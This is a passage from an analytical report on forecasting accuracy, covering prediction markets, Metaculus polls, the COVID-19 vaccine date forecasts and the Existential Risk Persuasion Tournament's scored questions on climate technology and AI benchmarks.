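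The 619 questions are also only about half of the 1,200. SciCast lasted 18 months, so only questions settled in that time counted. The 0.3 therefore measures short-range technology forecasts and excludes the most distant milestones.

IARPA claimed that independent testing found SciCast "exceeds current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%", without naming the benchmarks. The university's launch announcement had used the same percentage before SciCast had a record of its own. It described a two-year test on geopolitical questions, in which the improvement was over a simple average of people's forecasts. The test's dates and subject match DAGGRE. IARPA may have tested SciCast separately and found a similar figure, but "up to" would still mean that 40% was the best result, not the typical one. A simple average is also fairly easy to beat. According to Goldstein, the winning team in IARPA's geopolitical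 tournament, which used polls for its best forecasts, beat the tournament's benchmark by more than 50%.

### Questions that outlived the market

In January 2014, SciCast gave slightly more than a 50% chance that Amazon would deliver by drone before the end of 2017. The university described the question as being about commercial delivery, but the question on the site was only whether Amazon would "deliver its first package using an unmanned aerial vehicle". In December 2016, Amazon flew a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, England, in a small trial, which fits the site's wording. Regular deliveries to customers in the US began only in 2022, so by the university's description the answer was no. A forecast so close to 50% would have scored about the same either way.

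SciCast closed two and a half years before the drone question's deadline, so none of its users collected points for being right about it. While the market was open, their scores depended on the value of their holdings at current prices. A user could do well on the drone question by guessing which way other users would move the price, whatever Amazon did later.

Other questions had similar problems. Windows 10 came out in July 2015, a month after SciCast closed. Google stopped selling the test version of Glass to individuals in January 2015 and never released the consumer version, so there was no consumer price to forecast.

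### Why distant milestones are hard to price

Even on an exchange that never closes, prices for distant events are unreliable, because traders could earn a return on their money elsewhere. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and a stake in a prediction market earns no interest. A "yes" contract with a 50% chance of paying a dollar in five years is worth 50 / 1.05⁵ = 39 cents today, so a trader who knows the chance is 50% has no reason to pay more than that. The "no" side is also worth 39 cents, and it costs a dollar minus the price of "yes", so it isn't worth buying until "yes" costs more than 61 cents. Even traders who know the true chance therefore have no reason to correct a price between 39 and 61 cents.

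The range widens with time, and for unlikely events it is lopsided:

| Time until the contract pays | Uncorrected prices if the true chance is 50% | Uncorrected prices if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48–52 cents | 10–14 cents |
| 5 years | 39–61 cents | 8–29 cents |
| 10 years | 31–69 cents | 6–45 cents |
| 20 years | 19–81 cents | 4–66 cents |

A contract on an unlikely event can stay far too expensive because betting against it ties up most of a dollar for years to win a few cents. Prices therefore tend to drift towards 50%. This also affects median dates inferred from a series of contracts. If the probability that a milestone has been reached rises by 4 percentage points a year around the median, a price that is 11 cents off moves the median date by almost three years.

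Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites evidence of this bias from Intrade, a real-money exchange that closed in 2013. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before an event, but for distant events, likely outcomes were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. Maresca notes that traders also have less information about distant events, which makes it hard to tell how much of the error comes from tied-up money.

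A trader can sell before the outcome is known. Someone who buys at 45 cents, expecting others to see the mistake within a year, can plan to sell at 50. This narrows the range of wrong prices that go uncorrected, but only if the trader is confident about what other people will soon believe.

The two largest exchanges now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. If an exchange paid 4% while savings earned 5%, the range for the five-year contract would shrink from 39–61 cents to about 47–53 cents, provided the price stayed steady. The interest payments change with the price because the exchanges calculate them on a position's current value. Someone who pays $500 for contracts that then lose half their value receives interest on $250.

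By February 2026, no market longer than a year and a half had finished under the new policy, so Maresca simulated the effect with AI language models as traders. Some markets paid out after four days and others after two years, but the traders had the same information in both. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, far less than the error on Intrade. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%.

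The simulation is good evidence that paying interest draws people into markets that resolve far in the future. It is weaker evidence that the original bias was small, because AI traders tend to be more consistent than people and Maresca's markets lasted two years rather than twenty.

### Markets, polls and superforecasters

In the experiment described in the first section, team polls combined by an algorithm produced more accurate forecasts than a prediction market. That market had no automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues note in their newer study that it was less accurate than the polls when a question was months from being settled but matched them in the last few weeks.

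The newer study repeated the contest in the tournament's fourth season, with Hanson's rule in the markets. It also compared ordinary participants with superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. These are the average scores on 136 questions, on the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2:

| | Prediction market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
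| Superforecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Choosing superforecasters improved accuracy by about 21%, even though there were fewer than a third as many of them. A simple average of their answers did 15% better than the full algorithm applied to the ordinary teams. The polls' small lead over the markets could easily have been luck. Who made the forecasts therefore mattered more than how the organisers combined them.

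Teamwork may account for some of the polls' lead over the markets, because people in the polls could discuss questions with their teammates while traders worked alone. Selection may also have affected the comparison, because the organisers didn't assign the superforecasters at random. Most of them stayed with the system they already knew or chose one themselves. Markets were as useful as polls for finding talent, since top earners from the markets forecast as well in later polls as people who had qualified through polls.

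More recent evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by AI systems and people. *The copier line* compares ForecastBench entries with market prices on the same questions. The superforecasters' median forecast scored slightly better than the market price, by 0.017, and one AI system, Cassi, beat the price by a little more. Of the 527 entries, most of them from AI systems, 442 scored significantly worse than the price.

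All this makes superforecasters a better choice than a large open market for geopolitical questions over a few months. Half of the questions in the tournament lasted 82 days or less. A record of good short-range political forecasts may be worth much less for predicting a technology twenty years away, and specialists may know things that a generalist can't learn quickly.

### Kalshi, Polymarket and Hypermind

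The best recent comparison of the commercial exchanges comes from one of the operators. Hypermind runs markets with play money and shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed 1,141 of the company's own markets and set them beside data on the two large real-money exchanges from Brier.fyi, an independent project. The scores below use the Brier scale from 0 to 1 and the price halfway through each market's life:

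| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets compared | 1,141 | 259 | 183 |
| Elections and geopolitics | – | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Economy | – | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Science, technology and health | – | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| Sports | – | 0.252 | 0.336 |
| All subjects | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |

Hypermind has few sports markets, and sport was the hardest subject on the other two exchanges. Polymarket's score improves to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151 with Hypermind's mix of subjects. The way Hypermind counts markets with many possible outcomes also helps its score. For example, a forecaster who knew nothing would score 0.09 on a market with ten equally likely candidates by giving each one 10%. Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three are in the same range, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

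The percentages in the report imply only about 28 science, technology and health markets on Polymarket and 37 on Kalshi. The exchanges asked different questions, so Polymarket's better score may just mean that its questions were easier. About 4% of Hypermind's markets were on these subjects, but the report gives no separate score for them. It also doesn't separate short markets from long ones. Each market is scored at its midpoint, which is five days before the end for a ten-day contract and a year before the end for a two-year contract.

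All three exchanges look very well calibrated, with average errors of 1.6 to 2 percentage points. But 88% of the 347,373 Kalshi markets in this test had prices between 45% and 50%, mostly on short, recurring contracts that were close to a coin toss, so good calibration on them takes little knowledge. More impressively, Kalshi's other 42,309 markets had an average error of only 0.7 points.

Hypermind's forecasts showed real skill. Its yes-or-no questions resolved "no" 62% of the time, so a forecaster who gave "yes" a 38% chance every time would have scored 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Hypermind scored 0.22, less than half of that. Servan-Schreiber compared the prices with a forecaster who was always certain of "no", which is too easy a baseline because the scale penalizes wrong forecasts most heavily when they are certain.

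Servan-Schreiber concludes that traders don't need to risk real money to produce accurate prices, but the results and SciCast's experience suggest that they need some reward. Hypermind has paid out €72,000 over 12 years on the markets in its analysis, and SciCast offered about $64,000 in a single four-month contest.

Markets do well at the shortest range, judging by the title of *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026). Weather traders learn the next day whether they were right and can then use their money again, while traders in technology milestones have to wait longer for both.

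### Contracts on science and technology

Markets on science have had their clearest success in predicting whether published findings hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. *Predicting replicability* (2021) combined several projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. Giving the same answer every time would therefore have been right about half the time. If a price of 50% or more counts as a forecast of success, the markets predicted 75 outcomes correctly and surveys of the participants predicted 68. The markets were more reliable when they predicted failure, as only three of the 31 findings they rated unlikely to replicate did so. They overestimated the other 72, of which 25 failed.

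Those markets covered experiments that researchers had already arranged to run. Discoveries are harder to forecast, because nobody knows whether there is anything to find. *Immanuel Kant on Supersymmetry* (2010) describes Intrade contracts on whether physicists would discover a supersymmetric particle, a kind predicted by some theories, by the end of 2010, 2011 or 2013. They haven't found one. Intrade stopped trading in March 2013, before the last of those deadlines. SciCast also closed before all its questions could be resolved.

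Foresight Exchange, a play-money site, has avoided that problem for longer than most. Twardy lists it as possibly the longest-running prediction market but gives no figures for its accuracy, and longevity alone doesn't show that its prices were accurate.

In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compared some current market prices with experts' views. The two were close on climate, where traders and experts could use the same temperature data. The chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record was 34% on Polymarket, 32% on Kalshi and 28% in climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection.

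Quantum computing had no such data to anchor the price. Polymarket gave a 3% chance that a quantum computer would work out the private key to an existing Bitcoin address by the end of 2026, and a 16% chance by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought these dates were probably too optimistic. The 3% may mean very little, because with seven months to go, a trader who was certain it wouldn't happen would have had to tie up 97 cents to make 3 cents, about what a savings account at 5% would pay. For the end of 2027, forgone interest explains a price of at most 7%, even if the position itself earned no interest, so most of the 16% must have come from something else, such as traders who thought a breakthrough was possible, or too few sceptics willing to bet against one.

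## Metaculus and the forecasts of COVID-19 vaccine dates

Forecasters in a prediction poll don't tie up money, so organisers can ask about distant dates without the distortions that affect long contracts on an exchange. But a poll produces no market price, so organisers must decide how to combine hundreds of probabilities into one. Metaculus has done this for science and technology questions since 2015. In 2020, its users were one of several groups that tried to forecast the date of a COVID-19 vaccine.

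### From many probabilities to one

Some of the forecasts in a poll are always out of date. Suppose 80 people give a rocket launch a 30% chance, the rocket then passes an important test, and 20 more people give it 80%. The average of all 100 forecasts is 40% and the median is still 30%, even though everyone who knows about the test thinks 80%. In the last season of the geopolitical tournament, Atanasov and colleagues therefore used only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams.

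Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight and takes the median, which a few extreme answers hardly affect. In *Kairosis* (2024), which covers 650 Metaculus questions, individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.179 and the median forecast scored 0.138 (lower is better). The median is a safe choice, but some individuals usually beat it. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022) reports that the median was closer to the truth than 62% of 2,021 individual predictions.

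In the tournament's ordinary teams, weighting by past record gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a middling one. For years, Metaculus published a second forecast that took users' records into account.

The last step is *extremizing*, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. If *p* is the pooled probability and *a* is an exponent greater than 1, the new probability is

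*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With an exponent of 2, a pooled 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and 30% becomes about 16%. Atanasov and colleagues fitted exponents to earlier seasons and got 1.5 for ordinary teams, which would raise 70% to 78%, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would raise it to 75%.

The case for extremizing is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who sees one toss come up heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. If two people saw different tosses and both saw heads, their combined evidence makes it three quarters, although the average of their forecasts is still two thirds. If both saw the same toss, two thirds is right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

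Even a small overcorrection can add a lot to a forecast's error. Moving a forecast from 70% to 84% lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens but raises it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. The move improves the average score only if events with a pooled forecast of 70% happen more than 77% of the time. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one kind of average, that a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to help than to hurt. People forecasting a technology twenty years away probably rely on much the same public evidence, which weakens the case for a large adjustment.

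Fifty per cent can also be the wrong point to push the average away from. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) recommends pushing it away from the prior, the probability before anyone saw their evidence. If only 20% of similar technologies arrive on time and several forecasters with separate pieces of good news average 40%, the combined evidence should raise the forecast above 40%, but the formula with an exponent of 2 lowers it to 31%.

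*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that dates have no natural midpoint, so the organisers have to choose one. If a panel's average is 2040 and the organisers increase its distance from the midpoint by half, a midpoint of 2050 gives 2035 and a midpoint of 2030 gives 2045.

Together, these adjustments improved the superforecasters' Brier score by about 10% over a plain average of their latest forecasts. The organisers gained about twice as much by choosing superforecasters.

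### Metaculus's record outside AI

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) categorized 4,229 Metaculus questions that had resolved by January 2026. About 60% concerned politics or economics, while 304 were on science and technology, 296 on healthcare and biology, and 194 on environment and energy. At most, the questions in these last three groups, 794 in total, could count as technology questions. The true number is lower because the science and technology group includes AI and the healthcare and biology group presumably includes many questions about case counts.

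The best published scores are older and cover all subjects together. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that 2,337 of 5,335 questions had resolved by March 2023. Over the full time that yes-or-no questions were open, the community's Brier score was 0.126 and the record-weighted forecast's was 0.120. Outcomes averaged about 0.37, counting "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, so a forecaster who answered 37% every time would have scored roughly 0.23. The community's forecasts were clearly informative, but average scores for individual categories ranged from about 0.04 to 0.30, excluding the extremes. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on space, energy, biotechnology or computing, none of which has a separate score here.

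Metaculus's track record from about the same time gives scores by how long before resolution people made the forecast:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community forecast | Record-weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

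Only 46 of the 1,710 questions were about AI, so removing them would barely change the first row. The rows cover different questions, and longer-lived questions tended to resolve "no" more often, which makes them easier. This may partly explain why accuracy seems to hold up well from one year to three. At five years the community did worse than someone who always answered 50%, but that row has only eight questions, which is too few to support a conclusion. The average Metaculus question in 2023 was due to resolve almost 28 years after publication, so most of the site's long-range forecasts will remain untested for decades.

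*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes the Metaculus community's forecasts over five years as closely aligned with outcomes, because roughly half of the observed frequencies lay within the 90% interval around perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have about 90% of them inside. The misses could still be small, since the intervals are narrow when there are many questions.

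Metaculus users compete for points, which gives them a reason to submit some forecasts that differ from what they believe. A question about whether a technology will arrive by a deadline usually settles early only if the answer is yes. Someone who thinks the chance is 50%, expects a "yes" to settle two years before a "no", and values points 10% less for each year of waiting does best by forecasting about 55%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that 202 Metaculus forecasters were calibrated differently on such questions than on questions with a fixed date, but couldn't establish that the incentive was the cause.

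### Who forecast the vaccine

Metaculus user Tamay wrote *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, a question about when at least 10 million people would have received such a vaccine. Tamay opened it on 16 March 2020, and 138 people had answered when it closed on 5 May.

Superforecasters at Good Judgment estimated when the US would have distributed enough FDA-approved vaccine for 25 million people. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid 19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off Forecasters Say* gives their 25 May probabilities as 9% by the end of March 2021, 34% by the end of September 2021 and 63% by the end of March 2022. A straight line between the last two gives a median of about January 2022.

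In the main survey of specialists, *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) emailed vaccine experts to ask for their best-guess, soonest and latest dates for three milestones. The 28 of 72 who replied had a median of 25 years' experience. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) lists the dates they gave.

The fourth group combined ten experts with 11 people from the top 1% of Metaculus users. For *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu surveyed them monthly from June to September 2020 and averaged their answers with equal weights. Each person took part in at least one of the four surveys, and each survey had an average of six experts and eight Metaculus users.

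| Forecasters and date (2020) | Event | Median | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 5 May | 10 million people vaccinated | Sept 2021 | March 2021–June 2022 (middle 50%) | 30 Jan 2021 |
| Superforecasters, 25 May | Doses for 25 million people distributed in the US | About Jan 2022 | 9% by March 2021, 37% after March 2022 | About 1 Feb 2021 |
| Experts, late June | Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | March 2021 | Dec 2020–July 2021 (soonest to latest) | 9 Nov 2020 |
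| Experts, late June | Available to people at highest risk, US or Canada | March/April 2021 | Feb–Dec 2021 (soonest to latest) | 14 Dec 2020 |
| Experts, late June | Available to the general public, US or Canada | Sept/Oct 2021 | June 2021–July 2022 (soonest to latest) | 19 April 2021 in the US |
| Mixed panel, July | Approval in the US or EU by any route | April 2021 | Oct 2020–July 2022 (80%) | Dec 2020 |
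| Mixed panel, July | 100,000 people given an approved vaccine | Sept 2021 | Jan 2021–Oct 2022 (80%) | Dec 2020 |
| Mixed panel, Sept | US emergency authorisation | Jan 2021 | Oct 2020–Nov 2021 (80%) | 11 Dec 2020 |
| Mixed panel, Sept | Standard US approval | Oct 2021 | Jan 2021–March 2023 (80%) | 23 Aug 2021 |

Every median in the table was too late. The milestones the experts forecast all arrived before even their soonest dates, but Kane and colleagues didn't attach a probability to "soonest", so we can't tell how surprising that should have been.

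### What counted as a vaccine

The milestones were spread over nine months, from the first trial results in November 2020 to standard US approval in August 2021. Two people with perfect foresight could therefore have given dates nine months apart for "the vaccine" if they meant different milestones.

How accurate the superforecasters look depends on how "widely available" is defined. Good Judgment used that phrase when it announced their question, and Bloomberg Businessweek reported a 9% chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021. The question's threshold was doses for 25 million people, or only about one American in 13. The US had distributed about 50 million doses, two for each of those people, by around the start of February, so the superforecasters had given only a 9% chance to what happened. But all US adults became eligible only on 19 April, the date in Metaculus' *When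 will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine be widely available for adults* (2020). By that standard, the news story's pessimism about the period before April was correct.

The outcome date could also depend on whether "FDA-approved" included emergency authorisation. If it didn't, the earliest possible date was August 2021, still about five months before the superforecasters' median, so the wording can't explain the whole error.

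The mixed panel estimated the gap between emergency authorisation and ordinary approval well once the organisers asked about them separately. In September it put them 285 days apart, and the actual gap was 255 days. Its earlier answers were less consistent. In July its median date for approval by any route, in the US or EU, was April 2021. In August its median for US emergency authorisation alone was February 2021, although this would have counted as approval under the July question and so couldn't have come earlier. News during August may have moved the dates, but some panellists had probably been thinking of the ordinary route in July.

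Changing a single number in a definition could have a similar effect. In Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020), the median forecast date for giving 10 million people a vaccine was February 2021 if the vaccine had to be more than 75% effective, and October 2021 if it had to be more than 95% effective.

### Slow science and slow delivery

The experts' forecast for general availability was about five and a half months too late, mostly because they expected trial results about four months later than Pfizer announced them. *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* gives the date of Pfizer's announcement. The experts also allowed about six and a half months between the results and general availability, but that step took a little over five.

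The mixed panel also underestimated how soon a vaccine would prove effective and how effective it would be. In June 2020 it gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December, and its median date for that result was August 2021. In August its median forecast for the efficacy of a vaccine with emergency authorisation was 50%, while Pfizer's vaccine showed 95%.

Metaculus users forecast an earlier vaccine date after Pfizer announced its results on 9 November 2020. On 30 October, they gave a 27% chance that 10 million people would have received a vaccine with more than 75% efficacy by 1 March 2021, according to Metaculus' *Will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate that has demonstrated an efficacy rate >75%* (2020). On 13 November, their median date for the same event was in February.

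Once the science was settled, the errors became small, with some forecasts too late and others too early. Metaculus' *When will an efficacious COVID-19 vaccine obtain emergency use authorization* (2020) closed on 1 December with a median of 16 December, five days after the actual authorization. In early 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday* reported a median of 19 May for general availability, a month too late. The final median in Metaculus' *When will 100M people receive a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate* (2020) was 23 March 2021, almost four weeks too early.

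The earlier forecasts were too late partly because they sensibly allowed for failure. The experts gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit, which would have delayed everything. Their median dates had to account for that possibility, and a success they considered 60% likely is weak evidence that their forecasts were bad. The groups' errors also aren't independent, because they all depended on the results of the same few trials.

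The mixed panel also overestimated how long delivery would take after approval. In July it expected five months between approval and the 100,000th vaccination, but it took days because manufacturers had made doses before approval. The superforecasters may have made the same mistake. Their median date for doses for 25 million people was about eight months after the panel's June median for approval, but the actual gap was less than two months.

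### Experts, superforecasters and the public

If doses under emergency authorisation counted, the superforecasters' 25 May forecast scored 1.11 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Giving each of the four periods a 25% chance would have scored better, at 0.75. A week earlier the superforecasters had been even more pessimistic, with a 51% chance that the event would come after March 2022. Later updates would have improved their score for the question as a whole.

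Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews nine of their other forecasts, on the reopening of schools, sport and travel. Eight scored below 0.2. Reopening depended largely on money and politics, which superforecasters may be better at predicting than vaccine trials. The review leaves out the vaccine question, so it isn't a full summary of how well superforecasters predicted the pandemic.

The experts' median dates were no more accurate than the public's. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans and Canadians. Their median dates for general availability were August and September 2021, slightly closer to the outcome than the experts' September/October. But the public's individual answers varied much more, and 54% fell outside the experts' soonest-to-latest range.

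In the mixed panel, the Metaculus forecasters scored slightly better than the experts on average, but the difference could easily have been luck. The experts did better on both approval-date questions that had answers by mid-2021. Only six of the panel's 26 questions had answers by then, partly because many required standard FDA approval, which no COVID-19 vaccine yet had.

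## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: hydrogen, carbon capture and AI forecasts scored

The mixed vaccine panel had too few settled questions to show whether specialists or practised forecasters did better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Slightly more than half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They mainly forecast the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, but they also forecast technology costs and AI test scores for the next few years, and some of these short-term forecasts have now been scored.

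### Four stages of argument

Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the members argued again before revising their forecasts. They could revise once more in the final stage. Each team also had to summarise its main arguments in writing, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Gordon and Helmer had regretted leaving such open criticism out of their Delphi study.

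Rewarding accuracy was difficult because some questions ran to 2100 and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, partly because feedback is so slow. The organisers therefore rewarded accuracy directly only on questions up to 2030. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how well they predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts. The organisers also offered prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

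The experts were an unusual sample. According to figures quoted in reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

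### Hydrogen and carbon capture

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores, which appeared that September.

The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about two climate technologies. Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air, captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

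These errors are in the opposite direction from those in the energy cost elicitations, where experts overestimated the future costs of solar and wind power. One possible reason is that solar and wind already had large markets, so production kept doubling and costs kept falling, which doesn't happen for a technology with few buyers. There are also few direct air capture plants, so delays to one or two large ones could account for much of the error in the direct air capture forecasts.

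### AI benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad

In AI, both groups expected too little. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. A fourth question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

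| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But all four depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved. If they are counted as a single surprise, the results still favour the experts, but only by a factor of between 2 and 4.

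The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were especially low. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. In July 2022, around the time of those forecasts, a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but their final forecasts were still too low, even though one forecaster's notes had cited as a warning Steinhardt's earlier finding that people had vastly underestimated progress on MATH.

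Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better in the first stage because they heard about Minerva in time. Another participant said in a comment on Steinhardt's post that they had sat out the MMLU question because they had learned the score of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, many months before the public did. Being close to the research helps with forecasts two years ahead, but advance news of the next model is much less useful for forecasts of 2050.

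Later AI forecasts have also tended to be too low, though not always. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%.

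### Experts, the public and two simple rules

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, counting experts only on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that gap could easily have been luck. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This helps explain why experts led on AI but not overall.

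Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The public presumably spent much less time on the questions, so the gap reflects effort as well as skill.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast did about as well as a participant at the 84th percentile. In a median, guesses that are too high partly cancel out guesses that are too low. But a median can't correct an error that most people share, which is why the medians for hydrogen and carbon capture were so inaccurate.

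Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median forecast showed weak signs of beating "no change" but not "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The advantage on unlikely events comes partly from how forecasts are scored. Suppose there are 20 possible disasters, each with a true chance of 2%. A forecaster who gives each one 2% is perfectly calibrated, but will score worse than someone who gives each one 0% if none happens, which is the case about two times in three. Over many such sets of questions the first forecaster does slightly better, with an average Brier score of 0.0196 against 0.0200 (lower is better), but it would take a very large number of questions to detect that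 difference.

The rules are also hard to beat because some variables change slowly. The share of electricity from wind and solar can't change much in two years, so repeating last year's figure or extending a straight line will give a close forecast. The same rules can fail badly when a variable changes quickly. A "no change" forecast for MATH made just after Minerva would have been 50%, and the record had reached 69.6% by June 2023. A rule can therefore score well on average and still miss the few changes that a planner most needed to know about.

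### How much 38 questions can settle

The 38 questions amount to fewer than 38 independent tests, because several concerned the same field. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of only 0.1, the formula in the first section would make them equivalent to about eight independent questions. With so few, a gap as large as the one between participants and the public would probably still show up, but a modest difference between superforecasters and experts could easily go unnoticed. Their near-tie is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

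The olympiad question also has the early-scoring problem described in the first section, since it asked for a year and can be scored now only because the event came early. The benchmark questions asked about results on a fixed date, so they are better evidence that both groups underestimated AI.

All 38 questions also came due within about three years. They test how well people anticipated the next AI models and the next few carbon capture plants, which is a different task from forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet.

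### Few people changed their minds

The two groups ended the tournament far apart on the risks it was mainly about. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
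| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. When the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them kept their earlier views, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

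Participants gave practical reasons for this. McCluskey thought the arguments were spread too thinly over 59 questions (the figure of 172 presumably counts each target year separately). The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of these, but McCluskey would have preferred to settle a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might pass human level. Another participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Others blamed the written comment threads or participants' loyalty to their own side. The high dropout among experts can't have helped.

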